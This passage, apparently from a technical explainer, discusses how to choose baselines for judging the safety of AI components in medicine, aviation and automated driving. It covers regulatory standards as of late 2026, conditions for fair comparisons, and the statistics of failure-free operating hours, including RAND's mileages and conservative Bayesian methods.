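A component can make a system safer even if it performs worse than the person it assists. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 40 of every 1,000 cancers, and an AI tool working alone would miss 100. When the radiologists can see the tool's marks, they find 20 of the 40 they used to miss but overlook 8 others because the tool did not mark them, so they now miss 28 instead of 40.

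change in harm = harm the component causes − harm it prevents + harm from changes in people's behaviour

This baseline comes closest to what patients and passengers care about. But a good overall result can hide a bad component, as the Therac-20's fuse hid faulty software. If the hospital later had the tool read some scans alone, the tool would miss 100 of every 1,000 cancers in those scans. An analyst should therefore count the component's own failures separately and repeat the comparison whenever the safeguards change.

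It is also hard to know what would have happened without the component, because hospitals that buy new tools may already be better than average. Introducing the tool at randomly chosen hospitals first would solve this. This method suits tools that advise a person or add a layer of protection.

### When no conventional program can do the job

Nobody has written rules that recognise pedestrians in ordinary video as well as learned detectors do. Delseny and colleagues write that machine learning offers capabilities out of reach of classical techniques. Companies have used it where they considered the benefits worth the added risk.

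The baseline is the person who does the job now or, if nobody does it, the system as it stands. For example, a rural clinic without an eye specialist could use an AI tool that finds 85% of the cases of a disease that now go undetected. Almost any tool looks good compared with no screening, so an analyst should ask what else the clinic could do. If it could send eye photographs to a specialist in another town, that service is the fair baseline.

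A component can also create new dangers, such as a car braking hard for no reason. These have no earlier record to compare with, so a written target is a better baseline for them.

### What regulators required in late 2026

Aviation regulators have kept their existing safety targets and are working out what new evidence to require. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to fit aviation into the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects them to "maintain the current level of safety". In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. The evidence includes checks on the quality of the training data, robustness tests and monitoring in service.

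In June 2026, EASA also released a draft concept paper covering reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and more advanced automation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second formal proposal would follow in 2026.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* similarly says that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. According to Airways, the roadmap's principles include working within the current safety framework, introducing AI gradually, and treating systems that have finished learning differently from those that learn in service. The agency also accepts, on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

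SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, are developing a joint standard intended to replace that assurance. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft due on 31 December. Like DO-178C, the standard covers development, so the failure rates would still come from the aircraft rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, describes uncertainty about how to certify AI and machine learning with confidence.

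ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in cars. The manufacturer derives the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification sets no universal failure rate.

Rules for complete driverless vehicles compare them with human drivers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote in the original text suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data, but manufacturers may use other measures.

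A UN forum approved global rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The main rule for Europe, UN Regulation 185, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations notice, 2026).

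This regulation and its companion for countries such as the United States both rely more on company processes and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the companion rule emphasises a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than a single pass mark. Under the proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer can model a reference driver, list the behaviours of a good driver, or combine the two. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same rule with quite different baselines.

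The United States has not committed to the companion rule's contents. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the draft was feasible and whether it conflicted with American standards. A country that cannot adopt the rule has to tell the UN why.

British law sets two baselines for automated vehicles. They must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use must make roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Department for Transport proposes to keep the first standard at "careful and competent", partly because nobody has defined a higher one or shown how to measure it. The department would test behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, assuming that vehicles that behave well will crash less.

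That assumption needs checking against crash data, because a car can do well in tests and still meet a situation the testers left out. According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation closed in September and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027.

The FDA uses another baseline for most moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer has to show that the new product is as safe and effective as a similar one already legally on sale. That older product may itself use AI, so a weak comparison can carry over from one generation to the next. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets manufacturers agree with the agency in advance on some future changes to AI software. The FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a draft, and the agency has put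 the final version on its lower-priority list.

| Rule or standard | Status in late 2026 | Baseline it implies |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's AI specifications | Proposed | Existing aircraft safety targets |
| FAA roadmap | Published strategy, not a rule | Existing aircraft safety targets |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft | None of its own; aircraft rules supply the target |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published, voluntary | The safety requirements of the vehicle function |
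| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended since 2022 | Manually driven vehicle in comparable service |
| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting the end of the objection period | Competent and careful human driver |
| UK safety principles | Draft | Careful and competent driver, and roads without automated vehicles |
| FDA device review | In force; broader AI guidance in draft | Usually a similar device already on sale |

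### Conditions for a fair comparison

For a comparison to be fair, the AI component and its baseline must do the same job. If a hospital gives an AI tool the easy scans and sends the difficult ones to a radiologist, comparing their error rates favours the tool. Comparing a driverless car with airbag software is unfair to the car, because the car does everything a driver did, while the airbag software performs one narrow function.

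Severity can make an even larger difference. Waymo's cars had 61 times as many crashes with any injury as crashes with a serious injury or death. Comparing all their injury crashes with aircraft hull losses would be unfair to Waymo, because it would treat minor injuries as equivalent to destroyed airplanes. Comparing only their serious crashes with every minor software fault in conventional cars would favour Waymo just as unfairly.

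Waymo's own figures show how much a baseline from different operating conditions can distort the comparison. Its Phoenix cars had 71% fewer injury crashes than local drivers, but the reduction would appear to be 92% if they were compared with San Francisco drivers. Its San Francisco cars had 90% fewer than local drivers, but the reduction would appear to be only 66% against Phoenix drivers.

The conventional program and the AI component should also be compared with the same mitigations in place. If pilots catch 99 of every 100 failures of a conventional program, its accident rate is a hundredth of its failure rate. Comparing that accident rate with the raw failure rate of an AI component makes the component look 100 times worse than it is. Comparing an AI component supervised by a safety driver with an unsupervised program favors the AI component in the same way.

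Product maturity usually favours conventional software. Engineers have had decades to find and repair its faults, and companies have withdrawn some of the worst versions. An analyst judging the technology should therefore compare both products at the same age, for example over their first million hours. But if the decision is what to install next month, the analyst should compare the mature program with the new component as they are, because passengers will be exposed to the current difference in reliability. Maturity can also favour the AI component when a developer counts the miles driven by old versions but leaves out the failures that later versions fixed.

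Finally, the comparison must count requirements faults for both conventional software and the AI component. Airliners have had no known hull losses from implementation faults, but at least four accidents have involved requirements faults. Excluding requirements faults would remove every accident from the conventional record while still counting the AI component's misjudgements. A developer could equally excuse those misjudgements by saying that the model behaved as trained.

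*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) warns that an algorithm can work as trained without working as intended. It also describes an FAA proposal that would require developers to show that the specified behaviour is right, that the product follows it, and that anything the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm. Judging both certified software and AI components this way includes failures caused by faulty requirements and failures of learned components that have no complete requirements.

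### One comparison worked through

Suppose a conventional function has had one dangerous failure in 10⁷ hours, and a company wants to replace it with an AI component. The measured rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but with only one failure, the two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a factor of about 220.

Now suppose the AI component has run for T hours without a dangerous failure. If both have the same failure rate, the single failure could have fallen in any of the hours in the two records with equal probability. The chance that it fell in the conventional record is

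P = 10⁷ / (10⁷ + T)

If T is also 10⁷ hours, this chance is 50%, so the AI component's failure-free record is very weak evidence that it is better. To show with 95% confidence that the component is no worse, P must fall to 5%, which requires T = 19 × 10⁷, or 190 million failure-free hours. If the AI component had failed once, it would need about 385 million hours.

The same test works with more failures. If the two rates are equal, each failure has a T ÷ (10⁷ + T) chance of being in the AI record, so the number of failures in that record follows a binomial distribution, given the total across both records. The analyst can then calculate how unlikely the observed split would be.

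The same method shows why "no significant difference" is a weak claim. If the AI component also ran for 10⁷ hours and failed six times, compared with the conventional program's one failure, its developer could truthfully report no significant difference. A one-sided test at the 5% level would find the AI component worse only if it failed at least seven times.

The number of failure-free hours depends on exactly what the developer has to show:

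| Claim about the AI component's failure rate | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Below 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, the conventional program's upper bound | 6.3 million |
| No more than ten times the conventional rate | 19 million |
| Below 10⁻⁷, treating the measured rate as exact | 30 million |
| No more than twice the conventional rate | 95 million |
| No worse than the conventional rate | 190 million |
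| Below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

The top row favours the AI component because it uses the highest failure rate consistent with the conventional program's record. The 30 million hours in the third row are too few to show that the AI component is no worse than the conventional program, because the conventional program's failure rate is uncertain.

A fleet of 5,000 airliners that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take almost 13 years to log 190 million hours. A million cars running 400 hours a year would do it in under six months. If the component's true failure rate were exactly 10⁻⁷ per hour, its chance of completing those hours without a failure would be about six in a billion. For an 80% chance, its rate would have to be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, some 85 times lower than the measured conventional rate. A regulator who demands this proof is therefore setting a much stricter standard than "no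 worse than conventional software". An initial limit of twice the conventional rate, with a limited fleet, would be easier to meet, but the regulator would have to justify the extra risk.

If neither the AI component nor the baseline has had a failure, no number of operating hours can show that the AI component is at least as reliable. This is the case for airliner hull losses caused by implementation faults. An analyst can then only compare upper bounds on the two failure rates or test the component against a fixed rate.

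### Kalra and Paddock's mileages

The best-known calculation of this kind is *Driving to Safety* (2016) by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than human drivers. American drivers cover about three trillion miles a year, so Kalra and Paddock could treat the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as known. To convert distance into time, they assumed 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

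| What the cars have to show | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the human rate, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 years |

They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Commercial fleets have shortened the timescale, and Waymo's total was already close to 275 million miles by mid-2026. But its headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't show whether the fleet would pass the test in the top row.

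The figure of 11 billion miles also applies only to showing a small improvement. If a car really caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the Poisson formula gives a test of about 580 million miles a more than 80% chance of showing that the car was safer. Showing that a car meets the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 450 million miles at an average of 15 mph.

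### Using prior evidence

These mileages don't account for evidence from simulation, closed-track tests or careful engineering. Bayesian methods can include such evidence, but a developer could choose starting beliefs that nearly guarantee the answer. Conservative Bayesian methods limit this choice. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied one to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

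The assessor states only one belief: a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable circumstances consistent with it. If the component is good, its rate is exactly ε. If it is bad, its rate is only just above the acceptable limit p, where a test is least likely to expose it. After T hours without failure,

P(rate ≤ p) ≥ θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

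To reach 95% confidence, the component needs

T = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

With a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour and a low value of 10⁻⁸, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs 8.3 million failure-free hours, compared with 30 million by the ordinary formula. One who starts out 50% confident needs 33 million, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 57 million. The method can therefore require more driving than the ordinary one, and it saves time only if there is strong evidence to begin with.

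A single failure can undo the benefit. The stated belief allows a good component to have a failure rate of zero, and one failure rules that out, so in the worst case the assessor's confidence falls to zero. To avoid this, the assessor has to also assume that no real component has a failure rate below, say, 10⁻¹⁰. A starting confidence of 90% would then rise to 99% after 30 million hours without failure, but fall to 15% after one failure in the same number of hours.

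Dong and colleagues propose deriving the initial confidence from their usage-weighted tests of the learned component. This is better than relying on the developer's reputation, but 90% is a high starting point. A developer would need about ten successes in ten projects to justify it under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, and few developers of AI components have ten comparable projects with known failure rates.

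### Equal averages, unequal risks

Two systems can cause the same average number of deaths in different ways. Suppose human drivers in a city cause ten deaths a year in separate crashes. An automated fleet causes none in most years, but each year has a 1% chance that a faulty update kills 1,000 people before anyone stops it. Both average ten deaths a year.

The automated fleet would still have a 90% chance of a perfect record over its first ten years. Adding more cars would not help reveal the danger, because they would all share the same update. Hours driven by identical cars are weak evidence about faults that affect them all at once. If the yearly risk stayed constant, showing with 95% confidence that it was below 1% would take about 300 years without such an event.

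This objection is strongest when the baseline is a human operator, because people differ. Conventional software also runs in identical copies, as the A320's version L104 did, so fleet-wide faults are no reason by themselves to prefer it to AI. Identical copies also have advantages. Lohn points out that engineers can test one program in depth, whereas nobody could examine every driver that thoroughly. A company can also repair the whole fleet with one update, and can limit the damage from a bad one by sending it to a few vehicles first.

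An average can also stay the same while harm shifts from one group to another. Suppose human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. An automated fleet that injured 40 occupants and 60 pedestrians would have the same total, but the risk to pedestrians would have tripled. The European definition of unreasonable risk refers to the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users, so on its own it would permit this shift. A regulator could prevent it by requiring that no group face a higher risk than before.

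Regulators then have to decide which groups to check. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that the UN rules count animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to discuss it further.

Separate limits for each group also require much more evidence. If wheelchair users account for 1% of the pedestrians that a fleet encounters, 30 million failure-free hours include only the equivalent of 300,000 hours of experience with them. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 10⁻⁷ per hour for pedestrians generally, but 10⁻⁵ for wheelchair users. Tests that include many wheelchair users can supply some of the missing evidence before the fleet encounters them on the road.
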